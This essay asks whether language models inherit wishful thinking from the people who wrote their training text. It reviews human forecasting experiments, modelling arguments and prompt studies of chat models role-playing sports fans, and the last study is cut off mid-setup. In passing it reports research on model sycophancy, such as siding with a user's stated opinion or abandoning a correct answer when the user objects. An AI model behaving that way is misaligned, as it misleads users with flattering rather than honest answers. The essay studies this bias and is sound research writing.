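# Do language models inherit wishful thinking from the people who wrote their training text?

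## How an author's hopes could reach a model's forecast

Wishful thinking is the habit of judging an outcome more likely because one wants it. Psychologists have run experiments on it since the early 1950s, usually by giving people a reason to prefer one result and then asking them what will happen. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from text that people wrote, and some of it discusses future events, such as the next election or the end of a war. Its writers often wanted a particular outcome, and some groups wrote far more than others. If models inherit wishful thinking, their forecasts should lean toward what the groups that wrote the most hoped for, and so might the details they make up where they lack a fact.

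Suppose two football clubs, A and B, are equally strong, but A has more fans, and they wrote most of the text about the two clubs in a model's training data. A user with no interest in either club asks for A's chance of beating B on Saturday, and the model answers 54%. The four points above 50% could come from the fans' hopes. They could also come from A's recent form or from the model's tendency to favour whichever club the question names.

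The claim about the fans, at least, is well founded. In *Optimism Bias in Fans and Sports Reporters*, Love, Kopeć and Guest (2015) asked American football fans how many games various teams would win that season. Fans predicted too many wins for the team they liked and too few for the teams they disliked. ESPN reporters were also too optimistic about the teams they were assigned to, so the bias extends to people who write for a living.

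### Desire, optimism and agreement

Wishful thinking is more precisely called desirability bias. In *Wishful Thinking about the Future*, Krizan and Windschitl (2009) use the term only when the desire causes the optimism and the forecaster cannot influence the result. A striker's expectation of scoring doesn't count, because the striker can try harder. The bias can appear in a likelihood judgement, such as "A has a 60% chance of winning", or in an outright prediction, such as "A will win". In experiments with people, desire affects outright predictions far more readily than likelihood judgements.

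Overoptimism is a wider term than wishful thinking and means expecting better results than occur, whatever the cause. A roulette player may expect a number because it seems due, and people may underrate their risk of a disease because they don't know the risk factors. Even when people tend to expect what they prefer, this doesn't show that the preference caused the expectation. Krizan and Windschitl point out that what voters know about a candidate can shape both how much they like her and how they rate her chances, so they trust experiments that change only what people want.

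A model can inherit wishful thinking without wanting anything itself. The writers' desires bias their text, and training on that text biases the model. Because those desires affect the forecast only indirectly, their influence is harder to identify than it would be in a person.

Acquiescence, a tendency to agree with or give a high probability to whatever statement is presented, can be mistaken for desirability bias. An acquiescent model would overrate "A will win" and, if asked separately, "B will win" too, whereas a fan of A would overrate only the first. Not all models lean toward agreement. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested models on about 38,000 question variations and found that they leaned toward answering "No" in English. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports strong leans in both directions,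 depending on the model.

Sycophancy is telling users what they seem to want to hear, so it can occur only when a user has shown a preference. Even then, the model's shift toward the user's opinion may be partly reasonable, since that opinion can be evidence. To account for this, *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) compares a prompt in which an unnamed third person predicts the outcome with one in which the user does. It counts as sycophancy only the extra change in the probability the model gives when the prediction is the user's.

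The label "optimism bias" is used even more loosely. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) applies it when a model rates good events as more likely, or bad events as less likely, to happen to itself than to an abstract person. A model can show this difference without overestimating the chance of good events or underestimating the chance of bad ones.

### What a text predictor learns

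Developers build a chatbot in two broad stages. In pretraining, they train a model to predict the next word across a very large body of text, adjusting its internal numbers to make the actual next word more probable. The result is a base model, which can continue almost any document but is an unreliable assistant. In post-training, they use examples, ratings and rewards to turn the base model into a chat model.

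Pretraining does not check sentences against the world, so a fan's confident wrong forecast is as good a training target as a right one. The model therefore learns most directly how often people write that a team will win, rather than how often the team wins. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) notes more generally that people leave ordinary events unsaid and discuss unusual ones at length, so how often events are described is a poor guide to how often they happen.

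Some arithmetic shows the size of the possible effect. Suppose the match is truly 50:50, with no draws. Fans of A write 70% of the text about it and fans of B write the other 30%. If every fan gives their own side a 60% chance, then B's fans are giving A 40%, and the average stated chance for A is

0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 40% = 54%.

Now suppose that the fans make outright predictions, and that 80% of them simply name their own side. The share of predictions that name A is

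0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 20% = 62%.

More generally, if A's fans write a share *s* of the text, the other side's fans write the rest, and each group leans *h* points toward its own side, the tilt toward A is (2*s* − 1) × *h*. The tilt is zero when both groups write equal shares (*s* = 1/2) or when the writers are neutral (*h* = 0).

The way a model selects its answer can enlarge the bias. A model that matched the proportions of outright predictions in its training text would write "A will win" 62 times in 100. If its operator set it to always select the most probable continuation, it would write "A will win" every time.

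*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) offers evidence on how closely models follow the balance of their training text. Krestnikov trained small models from scratch on mathematics problems that appeared with both right and wrong solutions. When the wrong solutions all followed one consistent false rule and made up half the text, the models in nearly every set-up showed no preference for the truth. When the false rule supplied 60% of the text, they preferred the false answer in 72% of pairs, and when it supplied 80%, they preferred it in 90%. Scattered errors had somewhat less influence. At 86 million parameters, the largest size in the main experiment, the correct answer got 59% of the probability shared between it and every error the generator could produce. Copying the frequencies in the text would have given it 50%. Partisan hope looks more like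 the consistent rule, since A's fans all err in the same direction. The comparison is loose, though, because these were tiny models doing mathematics, and Krestnikov makes no claim about commercial ones.

Style matters as well as volume. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) found in *Formality is Favored* that when training texts conflict, models favour formal writing with few spelling errors, apparently because such writing tends to agree with most of the training text. A polished column by a reporter who follows A might therefore influence a model more than the same number of words on a fan forum.

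### Results correct the record, but only afterwards

After a match, supporters of both teams report the same score. Match reports and league tables repeat it for years, and they can easily outnumber the predictions from the week before. Writers' hopes should therefore have little effect on the result a model gives for a well-known past event.

That correction is missing for events after a model's knowledge cutoff, the date when its training text ends. Any mention of Saturday's match in that text was written before the match was played, so the model has no report of the result. Text about earlier seasons may still keep its forecast close to 50%.

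Obscure past facts may be nearly as exposed to authors' hopes as future events are. Krestnikov cites earlier work in which the number of documents that mention a fact predicts how accurately a model recalls it. If only one side's newspapers covered a skirmish, the training text has no rival account to offset their slant. Where the model has no figure to recall, it may produce a fabrication, a specific claim or number that it makes up. Accounts of similar events are a plausible source for that number, and their slant could carry over into it.

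### Forces that push the other way

Writers dwell on threats as well as hopes. *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models* (2022) gives the example of plane crashes, which get far more news coverage than motorcycle crashes even though motorcycle crashes may well be more common. A model that copied those proportions would overestimate the risk of disaster and seem pessimistic. However, in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (2022), Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues asked models for the typical colours of objects and concluded that very large models can overcome some distortions of this kind.

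People also know the difference between wanting and expecting, and often express it in writing. For *i have a feeling trump will win* (Swamy, Ritter and de Marneffe, 2017), raters scored 3,543 tweets about contests separately for what the author predicted and what the author desired. One tennis fan wrote that the heart "wants Nadal to win tomorrow" but that the mind pointed to Djokovic. The team's classifier, which relied mainly on nearby words and sentence structure, took this for a prediction that Nadal would win. A reader of text can thus turn a hope into a forecast that the author never made. Still, counting the predictions in a larger set of tweets picked Oscar winners with about 81% precision. Text by people who want a particular result also contains information about the likely result, which a model would lose by ignoring such text.

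A model may even learn which sources to trust. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) replaced the names of famous people with random aliases and trained a model on definitions of those aliases together with questions and answers about the people. Each definition carried one of two random tags, one for definitions that always agreed with the answers and one for definitions that never did. The team then trained the model on new definitions without questions, and it learned more from those with the reliable tag. Pretraining text could teach a model to discount fans' predictions in the same way, because it contains many old predictions alongside the results that refuted them.

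The discount is probably incomplete. In that experiment the difference was small, and the model also absorbed something from the unreliable definitions. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, propose that models separate true from false by recognising clusters of authors who tend to be truthful. In their controlled tests, this worked only when the data contained such a cluster. Bookmakers might form one for football, but there may be none for a feud between two villages. Further training does not reliably fix the problem either. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) tested whether models track what is true or what merely sounds true, and found that the ability to tell them apart comes and goes during pretraining instead of rising steadily.

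### Three routes to a tilt

If a model leans toward A, the lean could have come from the training text, post-training, or the prompt, and each should leave different traces.

If a model's bias toward one team comes from its training text, the base model should show that bias before any post-training, even when a neutral user asks a neutral question. The bias should favor the team whose fans wrote more of the text, and it should be stronger for future matches than for famous past ones. The strongest evidence would be that changing the mix of training text changes the forecast.

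An optimistic bias from post-training should be weak or absent in the base model and appear in the chat model. It would probably extend to everybody's prospects, since the people who rate answers have no common reason to favor any particular side. Two chat models built on the same base could differ in this bias. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benade and Procaccia, 2026) describes how post-training can increase agreement with the user. If raters prefer answers that accept their premises, the scoring system that developers train on those ratings learns to score agreement highly, and training the model harder against that score makes it agree more.

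The two stages are less clearly divided than this suggests. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy at successive stages of training in three open models. The base models already sided with the user's stated opinion about 72% of the time on questions with two options. After training on example answers, the models showed at least 92% of the sycophancy they would show after the later training on ratings. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) examined 13 versions of open models and found that two behaviours had different origins. Base models already shifted toward a claim placed in the prompt, and shifted further when it came from a professor than from a stranger with a record of being wrong. The tendency to drop a correct answer because the user objects came mostly with post-training.

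If a model favours an outcome because of its prompt, the bias should disappear when the prompt is neutral and reverse when the model is given the opposite role, so that a model told to speak as a supporter of B favours B. In *Investigating Motivated Inference in Large Language Models*, Yongsatianchot and Marsella (2025) varied how desirable an outcome was and saw wishful thinking in only two models, and only in sports scenarios where the model played a character. Wording can also affect a model's answer without assigning it a role. In multiple-choice tests by Yao and colleagues, merely mentioning an option raised its probability by at least half as much as a professor's endorsement did.

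The prompt and the training text can also work together. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, argue that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. On that view, a model could learn from its training text how A's fans forecast, yet forecast that way only when someone asks it to play a fan. It would have inherited the ability to think wishfully but not the tendency to do so in ordinary use.

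### Three questions for any result

1. Is there a tilt? This calls for the signed error, the forecast minus the result with plus and minus kept. Over many 50:50 matches, forecasts of 54% for A give an average signed error of +4 points. The Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast chances and results (0 or 1), barely registers such a lean: lower is better, and it would be 0.2516 here against 0.2500 for a perfect forecaster. For invented facts, the comparison is with a reliable record or with the model's answer to the same question in another form.

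2. Does the tilt follow desire? It should favour the outcome that some identifiable group wanted, and it should switch sides when the wanted outcome does. A model that overrates every favourite, or every statement in front of it, fails this test even if the favourite happens to be the popular club.

3. Does it come from the text? A tilt toward A in a finished chat model is compatible with all three routes. Tracing it to the training text takes a comparison with the base model or a change in what the model reads, along with some idea of who wrote how much of it.

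## Human forecasters: cards, price charts, football and elections

Voters and sports fans tend to predict the outcome they want. Krizan and Windschitl collect examples in *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism* (2007), but argue that none of them proves wishful thinking. In the US presidential election of 1932, 93% of Franklin Roosevelt's supporters predicted that he would win, and 73% of Herbert Hoover's supporters predicted that Hoover would. In later elections, from 1952 to 1980, the correlation between the candidate people planned to vote for and the one they expected to win ranged from 0.42 to 0.68, where 0 would mean no relation and 1 a perfect one. In a survey of more than 1,000 soccer fans before a match, 93% predicted a win for their own team.

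The link between preferring a candidate and expecting that candidate to win can come from what voters know about the candidate, or from a bandwagon effect, in which people come to support whoever looks likely to win. A model trained on such voters' text could still pick up a lean toward their candidate, but it would have inherited their information or their tendency to support likely winners rather than their wishful thinking.

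Experimenters avoid this problem by randomly assigning which outcome each person wants. If a coin toss decides whether someone earns money when team A wins or when team B wins, the two groups should know and like the same things on average. Any systematic difference between their forecasts must then be due to the stake or something that comes with it.

### The marked-card task

The first experiments of this kind used playing cards. In 1951 the psychologist Marks told children what share of each pack was picture cards, and whether drawing a picture would win or lose them a point. She then asked whether they expected to draw one. When one card in ten was a picture, almost half the children expected to draw it if it would win them a point, and none did if it would lose them a point. Irwin repeated the task with undergraduates in 1953 and found a much smaller effect. Across all packs, 61% expected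 the marked card when it would win them points and 48% when it would lose them points.

These early versions had two weaknesses. The players had little reason to separate what they expected from what they wished, as another psychologist, Rotter, complained in 1954. And the person who announced what a card was worth also asked for the prediction aloud, so a tone of voice could have given a hint. Windschitl, Smith and colleagues (2010), in *The desirability bias in predictions*, designed a stricter version:

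1. The participant starts with $3 and faces 30 decks of ten cards. Each card in a deck carries one of two marks, such as Z or Y.
2. A screen that only the participant can see gives the stakes. In one deck a Z might win $1, in another the equivalent card might cost $1, and in a third it might be worth nothing. The other mark is always worth nothing.
3. The experimenter, who does not know the stakes, announces how many cards carry each mark. Between three and seven of the ten carry the one that may be worth money.
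4. The participant clicks on the mark that they predict. A correct prediction earns 25 cents, whatever the card itself is worth.
5. The experimenter shuffles the deck, picks a card and puts it on top, face down. Nobody learns the results until all 30 rounds are over.

A prediction cannot change the draw, so the best policy is to predict the more common mark every time and ignore the money. The 15 students instead predicted the key mark 68.7% of the time when it would win them $1, 50.0% when it was worth nothing and 38.0% when it would cost them $1. The gap was widest in decks split five and five. The group was small, but another 15 people gave similar results (66.7%, 54.0% and 40.7%).

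### Predictions move and probabilities mostly don't

In their review, Krizan and Windschitl pooled experiments that varied what people wanted and asked them about an outcome they could not control. They sorted the experiments by the kind of event and the kind of answer.

| | Outright prediction | Likelihood judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Games of chance | odds ratio 2.26 (12 samples, 841 people) | *g* = 0.01 (9 samples, 286 people) |
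| Contests, markets and other natural events | no studies | *g* = 0.20 (5 samples, 409 people) |

The odds ratio compares the odds that people predict an outcome when they want it with the odds when they don't. A ratio of 1 would mean no effect. A ratio of about 2.26 would result if 60% of people predicted a card they wanted and 40% predicted one they didn't want. The other measure, *g*, is the difference between two groups' average judgements, divided by how much individuals vary. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, and an odds ratio of 2.5 corresponds roughly to a medium effect. Desire therefore had a moderate effect on predictions about chance events and none on judgements of their likelihood. About half of the individual results for likelihood judgements were in the pessimistic direction.

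Paying for correct predictions or stressing accuracy made little difference. The odds ratio was 2.09 in experiments that did either and 2.31 in the others, but there were too few experiments to rule out a modest benefit.

The zero for likelihood judgements is weaker evidence than it looks, because somebody who has just heard that five cards in ten carry a mark can answer "50%" without thinking, which leaves no room for desire to affect the answer. In experiments on natural events, which supply no such number, desire had a small average effect that varied a great deal between studies. When Price assigned people at random to two darts teams, members of each team rated their own side's chance of winning 3 to 10 percentage points higher than their opponents did. Klein promised a $15 prize if a particular contestant won a dot-estimation game, and found a bias only among people who had seen evidence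 from the first round. In Krizan and Windschitl's own trivia contest, people were too optimistic about a teammate's chances on easy topics, such as fast-food chains, and too pessimistic on hard ones, such as baroque music, and the two errors roughly cancelled out.

### Guessing in the hoped-for direction

A person who knows that four cards in ten are marked Z, and would say so if asked, may still predict a Z. To explain this, Windschitl and colleagues proposed the biased-guessing account, in which people assess the evidence fairly realistically but guess in the direction they hope for when the final choice feels arbitrary. A Z will, after all, turn up 40% of the time.

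There were two main alternatives to the guessing explanation. Desire might distort how people see the evidence, so that four in ten looks like more when the card is worth a dollar. Or people might read the evidence correctly but require less of it before predicting something they want. Both processes should work just as well outside card games, whereas guessing should matter only where people have no reason to prefer one answer.

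To tell these accounts apart, the team replaced the cards with trivia questions, such as whether a blue whale or a lion makes the louder noise. Most people know something about whales and lions, so few would need to guess. Chance now decided whether the 39 participants would gain or lose a dollar if a particular answer was true, and they still earned 25 cents for being right. They chose that answer 57.9% of the time when they would gain from its being true and 52.3% when they would lose. This 5.6-point difference could be due to chance, whereas the difference with cards had been at least 26 points.

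The team then added questions that people had no basis for answering, such as whether Andrew Jenkins or Edward Walker invented the lava lamp. On these, 30 new participants chose the key answer 48.3% of the time when it would win them money and 30.8% when it would cost them money. That fits the guessing account, but there was also a gap on the ordinary questions this time (61.7% against 52.8%), and the two gaps were not significantly different in size.

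Another card experiment changed only the form of the answer. Participants who had to choose a mark chose the key one 72.3% of the time when it would win them money and 37.7% when it would lose them money. Others chose a point on a line that ran from "was definitely Z" through "equal chances" to "was definitely Y". Their average answers were 52.8% and 47.8% respectively, a borderline result. Even when the team counted only which side of the middle each answer fell on, the gap was 8 points, compared with 35 points for participants who had to choose a mark.

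Finally, 44 students gave two answers for each deck, one for their "statistical assessment" and one for their "hunch or intuition". Only the hunches were biased toward the outcome the students wanted. Almost all of this bias came from cards that would win money, since hunches about losing cards were about the same as hunches about cards worth nothing.

### "Who will win?" and "Who is more likely to win?"

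The review had found no experiments on outright predictions about natural events. Park, Windschitl and colleagues filled that gap in *People Express More Bias in Their Predictions than in Their Likelihood Judgments* by showing 269 students about six minutes of a close college basketball game. A coin toss had assigned each student a team, and the student would get a candy bar if that team won. The video stopped with ten seconds left, when the Red team led by one point and the White team had the ball.

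Some students then said which team they thought would win, and others said which team was more likely to win. A consistent person would give the same answer to both questions. But 75.4% of the students who made a prediction named their own team, compared with 48.9% of those who judged likelihood. In the likelihood group, about 70% favoured Red whichever team they had.

The guessing account had to change after this result. It had attributed the difference to the scale, because a slider lets people express uncertainty without guessing, but neither group here had a slider. Park and colleagues suggest instead that "Who will win?" prompts a hunch, while "Who is more likely to win?" leads people to consider the evidence. In a separate survey, 101 people rated both questions on a scale from 1 (definitely asking for an assessment) to 5 (definitely asking for a hunch). The prediction question averaged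 3.34 and the likelihood question 2.88, a real but modest difference in meaning.

Wishful thinking affected likelihood judgements more in a second contest, an obstacle race between two leading runners. After seeing pictures of most of the race, 82.4% of students predicted that their assigned runner would win. When asked who was more likely to win, 67.6% favoured him, and 64.7% did so on a six-point likelihood scale. Without bias, random assignment would produce about 50% on each measure.

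Most of the difference came from students assigned to the runner who was in second place throughout. Of these, 82.3% predicted he would win, but only 44.2% of those who got the likelihood question said he was more likely to. Evidently many supporters of an underdog can see that he is behind and still predict he will win. Park and colleagues mention a similar mismatch among petroleum experts, many of whom predicted that an exploratory well would succeed after putting its chances below 30%. The experts weren't randomly assigned an outcome to hope for, so desire is only one possible reason for their predictions.

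### Close contests

If people guess hopefully when the evidence gives no clear answer, their bias should be greatest in close contests. Windschitl, Miller and colleagues tested this in six studies, most of them with toy cars (*The Desirability Bias in Predictions under Aleatory and Epistemic Uncertainty*). Each student received a random team of cars and earned points toward a snack whenever one of those cars won a race. Some cars looked clearly faster than others, and students could pick up and inspect the two competitors before each race.

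In the first study, with 53 students, desire affected predictions a great deal when the cars were evenly matched but very little otherwise. For evenly matched pairs, students on the yellow team predicted a yellow win 74.6% of the time, compared with 43.0% for students on the blue team, a gap of 32 points. When the blue car looked faster, the figures were 9.8% and 2.0%. When the yellow car looked faster, they were 85.3% and 82.5%, which is not a reliable difference.

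Across all the studies, the average bias was large, at 1.11 on a scale comparable to that of *g*. The extra bias under balanced evidence was 0.35. This extra bias was clear in the pooled data but not in every study, and it was weakest in the studies that included no truly even contests.

The team also expected luck to increase the bias, because a random result gives a person an excuse to back the weaker side. They ran some races on smooth tracks and others on a board covered with bumps and posts, where the slower car had a better chance. Students understood that chance played a larger part on the rough board, but their bias hardly changed. In a second game, two imaginary robots competed to find the grid with more squares of a given colour. The bias was about 13 points when the whole grid counted and about 20 when a randomly chosen section decided the winner. Pooled over both games, the effect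 of luck was estimated at 0.12, which was not clearly different from zero.

That is a problem for the guessing explanation, because the bias was also significant where luck played almost no part. Guessing may still explain the card results. For contests, the safer conclusion is that people's wishes can influence their predictions when the sides are closely matched.

### Wheat prices and electric shocks

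Much of this evidence could mean that people know the true chances and are hopeful only in their predictions. Two other lines of research suggest that desire can also affect what people believe.

Mayraz (2011), in *Wishful Thinking*, showed 145 students at Oxford charts of past wheat prices, adapted from real stock prices. They had to predict the price on a later day, between £4,000 and £16,000. "Farmers" would sell wheat on that day and earned more if the price was high. "Bakers" would buy it and earned more if the price was low. In most sessions, each £1,000 of the price changed a student's earnings by £1. Everybody saw the same charts and could also earn a bonus for an accurate prediction.

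On average, Farmers predicted prices £452 higher than Bakers did (standard error £123), a gap of about 4% of the possible range. The true difference in beliefs may have been larger, because a cautious Farmer has a reason to predict a low price, since the bonus would then arrive when the wheat sold badly. After the experiment, 13 students admitted that they had sometimes reported something other than their best guess. Mayraz left them out, and including them would lower the gap to £390.

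He used the bonus to compare two theories. In the first, called Optimal Expectations, people choose how hopeful to be by weighing the pleasure of looking forward to a good result against the cost of being wrong. In the second, Mayraz's own, desire distorts belief without any such weighing. The probability that a person gives to each possible price equals the probability she would give it with nothing at stake, multiplied by *e*^(ψ*f*) and then scaled so that all the probabilities add up to 1. Here *f* is what that price would earn her, and ψ measures how optimistic she is. If her undistorted belief follows a bell curve with variance σ², and she earns κ for each extra pound on the price, then her expected price rises by

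ψ × κ × σ².

In Optimal Expectations, the rise is proportional to

κ × σ² / α,

where α is the size of the accuracy bonus. Both theories imply more bias when people have more at stake or are less certain. Only Optimal Expectations implies that paying for accuracy reduces it, and in exact proportion: a bonus five times as large should leave a fifth of the bias.

The gap between Farmers and Bakers did not shrink as the maximum bonus rose. It was £298 in sessions with a maximum bonus of £1, £569 with £2 and £645 with £5. The apparent rise could easily be chance, but the data are inconsistent with the steep fall that Optimal Expectations predicts (*p* = 0.014). As both theories predict, the gap was larger on the charts where students felt less sure (£635) than on the others (£269). Students who were more confident in their predictions also appeared more biased (£628 against £276), although this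 difference was less certain. If the students had thought the task hopeless and written down whatever price they liked, the less confident ones should have shown the larger gap.

Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues (2022), in *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking*, studied fear instead of hope in four experiments with 1,116 people. In the first, 60 volunteers judged whether a striped patch, shown for 0.15 seconds, tilted left or right. If it tilted in one particular direction, a mild electric shock to the wrist followed one time in three, whatever the volunteer answered. Volunteers had good reason to be accurate, because their answers couldn't prevent the shock and accuracy could win them up to €20. Yet they were less accurate at recognising patches that meant a possible shock. They also stated how confident they were, under a rule that paid best for honest probabilities, and the results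 for confidence were similar.

The other three experiments took place online, and participants faced the threat of losing money. The same bias appeared each time, and it was stronger when the patterns were harder to tell apart. In the first three experiments, when the reward for accuracy was raised, by as much as 200 times, people took longer and reported concentrating more, but they became neither more accurate nor less biased.

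In the fourth experiment, participants had up to 40 seconds to decide whether a field of 100 dots contained more red or more blue, which gave them time to count. About 40% of them counted more often when the reward was high, and those people became more accurate and less biased. Money helped when it led people to collect better evidence. Mayraz's students had only a chart of past prices and could not collect more evidence, which may be why larger bonuses did not help them.

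### The salience objection

Random assignment rules out many explanations, but promising people money for an outcome both makes them want it and draws their attention to it. In *Predicting World Cup results*, Bar-Hillel, Budescu and Amar (2008) tried to separate these effects. They asked people for the probabilities that various soccer teams would win their next World Cup matches, and promised them money if one randomly chosen team won. People gave that team a higher probability of winning than did people who would earn money if its opponent won. This looks like wishful thinking, even in a judgement of likelihood.

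In a follow-up study, the researchers drew attention to one team but promised no money. Participants again rated that team as more likely to win. Bar-Hillel and colleagues concluded that attention alone might explain the first result, and that wishful thinking "still remains elusive".

The objection is strong for experiments in which people are given a team, because the team they want to win is also the one they have in mind. It is weaker where researchers draw attention to a bad outcome. In the marked-card task, a card that would cost $1 stands out as much as one that would win $1, but students predicted it less often than a worthless card (38% against 50%). Attention should also have made a threatening pattern easier to report, but Engelmann's volunteers missed it more often. Mayraz's experiment is further evidence against the objection. The Farmers' chart had an arrow at £4,000, their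 cost of production, and the Bakers' chart had one at £16,000, the price they would get for their bread. If people had predicted prices closer to the marked figure, Farmers would have predicted lower prices than Bakers.

Salience probably explains some of the bias in the team experiments, but it cannot explain all of the bias elsewhere. Language models have a similar weakness, since just mentioning an option can raise the probability they give it.

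### Football fans and voters

Outside the laboratory, people have stronger desires and more chances to learn from their mistakes. Massey, Simmons and Armor (2011), in *Hope Over Experience*, collected weekly predictions from fans of American football's National Football League throughout the 2008 season. Despite a reward for accuracy and plenty of feedback, the fans were as optimistic about their favourite teams after four months as after four weeks.

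The fans' picks became more accurate as the season went on, but the fans stayed just as optimistic about their own teams, according to *Irrational Optimism*, an Association for Psychological Science article about the study. The researchers could not randomly assign favourite teams, so they compared games that differed in how much fans liked each side and in how the teams matched up. They concluded that desire caused the optimism. This evidence is weaker than random assignment would provide, but it comes from people who really cared about the result.

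Larger rewards don't seem to stop fans' wishful thinking either. Simmons and Massey, in *Is optimism real?* (2012), asked football fans to predict the winner of a single game and promised either $5 or $50 for a correct answer. About half were partisans, whose favourite team was playing, and the rest were neutral about both teams. Partisans were much more likely than neutrals to pick the partisans' favourite, even with $50 at stake. This agrees with Mayraz's result for much smaller sums.

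In a survey of fans by Love, Kopeć and Guest, the predictions for favourite teams added up to more than 300 wins, according to Pacific Standard's *Hope, the Quintessential Sports Fan Emotion*. The regular season had 256 games, so the total was at least 17% too high. That total shows that fans as a group were overoptimistic, but it doesn't show why.

The experiments also help interpret voters' predictions in the 1932 election. The share predicting a Roosevelt victory was 66 percentage points higher among his supporters than among Hoover's, assuming that everyone in Hoover's camp who did not predict a Hoover win expected Roosevelt to win. In Park and colleagues' basketball game, a coin toss and a candy bar produced a gap of 50 percentage points between the two sides' predictions. Desire could therefore account for a large part of a gap like the one in 1932 if the race were close.

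But Roosevelt won the 1932 popular vote by nearly 18 points, and the toy-car results suggest that desire has little effect when one side is clearly stronger. Perhaps Hoover's supporters did not know how far behind he was. Modern opinion polling had not yet begun, and people who mostly met other Hoover voters would have had good reason to think he was popular. In that case, much of the gap came from what voters had seen and heard.

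The link between hope and expectation has also appeared among investment managers, who forecast professionally. As with voters, the link alone does not show whether the hope or the expectation came first.

### What this predicts for written text

If people write as they answer in experiments, the form of a forecast should matter as much as the writer's loyalty. The basketball game gives an idea of the size. Suppose that supporters of Red and White each write one sentence about the last ten seconds, and that they favour the two teams at the rates Park and colleagues found. The share of sentences that favour Red would then depend on who wrote them:

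| Writers | Sentences saying who will win | Sentences saying who is more likely to win |
|---|---|---|
| 70% Red supporters, 30% White | 61% favour Red | 70% favour Red |
| Half and half | 51% | 70% |
| 30% Red supporters, 70% White | 41% | 69% |

The majority view in the outright predictions changes with the makeup of the crowd, while likelihood judgements barely change. If White's supporters wrote most of the text, most sentences would name White, although students who judged likelihood mostly favoured Red. A model that learned from the predictions could inherit a lean that it would not get from likelihood judgements by the same people. This difference may not always hold, since likelihood judgements in the obstacle race also leaned toward the writer's own side.

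The lean should also be larger for close contests. In the first toy-car study, changing a person's team moved predictions by 32 points when the cars were evenly matched and by 3 to 8 points when they were not. Writers' hopes should therefore influence text about a final between two equal teams more than text about a champion playing a team of amateurs. Similarly, an election tied in the polls would be a better place to look for inherited wishful thinking than a landslide.

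Partisan writing should show more wishful thinking than neutral writing, and experience may not correct this bias. The football fans of 2008 saw results every week and were still overoptimistic about their teams at the end of the season. A fan forum's archive would therefore contain overoptimistic predictions for each round of games, even though the writers knew the earlier results.

Wishful thinking could be stronger or weaker in published text than in experiments, because participants in an experiment all have to answer, whereas writers choose when to make a forecast. Fans who expect their team to lose may keep quiet, leaving hopeful fans to write most of the predictions. Others may make a point of predicting defeat to limit their disappointment, and Engelmann and colleagues found that some people consistently lean toward the outcome they fear.

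## Models given a stake in the outcome

In Park and colleagues' basketball study, a coin toss gave each student a team to hope for. A sentence in the prompt can likewise tell a language model which team to hope for. In spring 2025, Yongsatianchot and Marsella adapted the study this way for four chat models: GPT-4o, Gemini Flash 2.0, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and DeepSeek V3. They wanted to know whether models can simulate a human bias, so they did not investigate where any bias came from.

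### An urn, a hurricane and two sports

Each prompt described an event, stated the chance of a particular result, and asked the model for its own estimate between 0 and 100%. In the urn setting, someone draws one ball from 100 pink and blue balls in unknown proportions, and the model estimates the chance that it is blue. The other settings were a hurricane approaching Florida, an American football match between the Orlando Sharks and the Miami Dolphins, and a match of quidditch, the flying sport in the Harry Potter books. Quidditch was included because training text contains much less about it than about football.

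The stated chance was 25%, 50% or 75%. The prompt attributed it to either 100 or 10,000 simulated trials, because an estimate from fewer trials is less precise and should leave more room for wishful thinking.

The researchers then varied how desirable the result was, in five steps. A blue ball could lose the player $10,000 or $100, make no difference, or win $100 or $10,000. In the sports settings, the model's character ranged from a passionate supporter of one team, through a neutral spectator, to a passionate supporter of the other. The hurricane version is less convincing because a hit counted as "desirable" if the character had already paid to evacuate, but someone who has paid for a hotel may still hope the storm misses their house.

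Finally, the researchers varied the model's role. They gave it no role, asked it to imagine being in the situation, or told it to answer as Taylor, a 45-year-old professional living in Florida. They ran every combination ten times.

No model showed wishful thinking about the urn, even with $10,000 at stake. The clearest effects came from two models playing Taylor at a sports match. When the stated chance of a Sharks win was 50%, Claude Sonnet 3.7 gave an average of 66.5% as a die-hard Sharks fan and 40% as a die-hard Dolphins fan. DeepSeek V3 did much the same for quidditch, where the question was whether the Griffins would beat the Thunderbirds:

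| Stated chance of a Griffins win | DeepSeek V3 as a Thunderbirds supporter | DeepSeek V3 as a Griffins supporter |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 16.5% | 40.0% |
| 50% | 33.0% | 62.5% |
| 75% | 26.0% | 82.5% |

The 26% in the bottom row seems too far below the stated 75% to be wishful thinking, even for a very hopeful Thunderbirds supporter. The stated figure left the Thunderbirds a 25% chance, so DeepSeek may have answered for its own team by mistake. It did not do this in the top row, where the same mistake would have produced an answer near 75%.

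Other effects went in only one direction. Sonnet raised its estimate of a quidditch team's chances to 60.5% when given a strong stake in the team winning, but did not clearly lower it when given a stake in the team losing. DeepSeek and Gemini did the same in football. The number of simulated trials made no difference. Asking the model to imagine being a die-hard fan produced a clear bias in both directions only when the model was also playing Taylor.

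When the bias appeared, it was large. Sonnet's answers as the two fans were 26.5 points apart, compared with at most 10 points for the players in Price's darts experiment. The situations differ, since Sonnet's prompt described a championship final that would mean everything to the fans. Still, a model playing a supporter may exaggerate what a real supporter would say.

### Hope on request

In a second experiment, the researchers used the urn again, with a stated chance of 50%, and added six models. Four of these were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. In one prompt, the researchers told the model playing Taylor to consider human biases and let the character's emotions guide it where appropriate. In another, they added the sentence "You feel really hopeful about the outcome" to these instructions.

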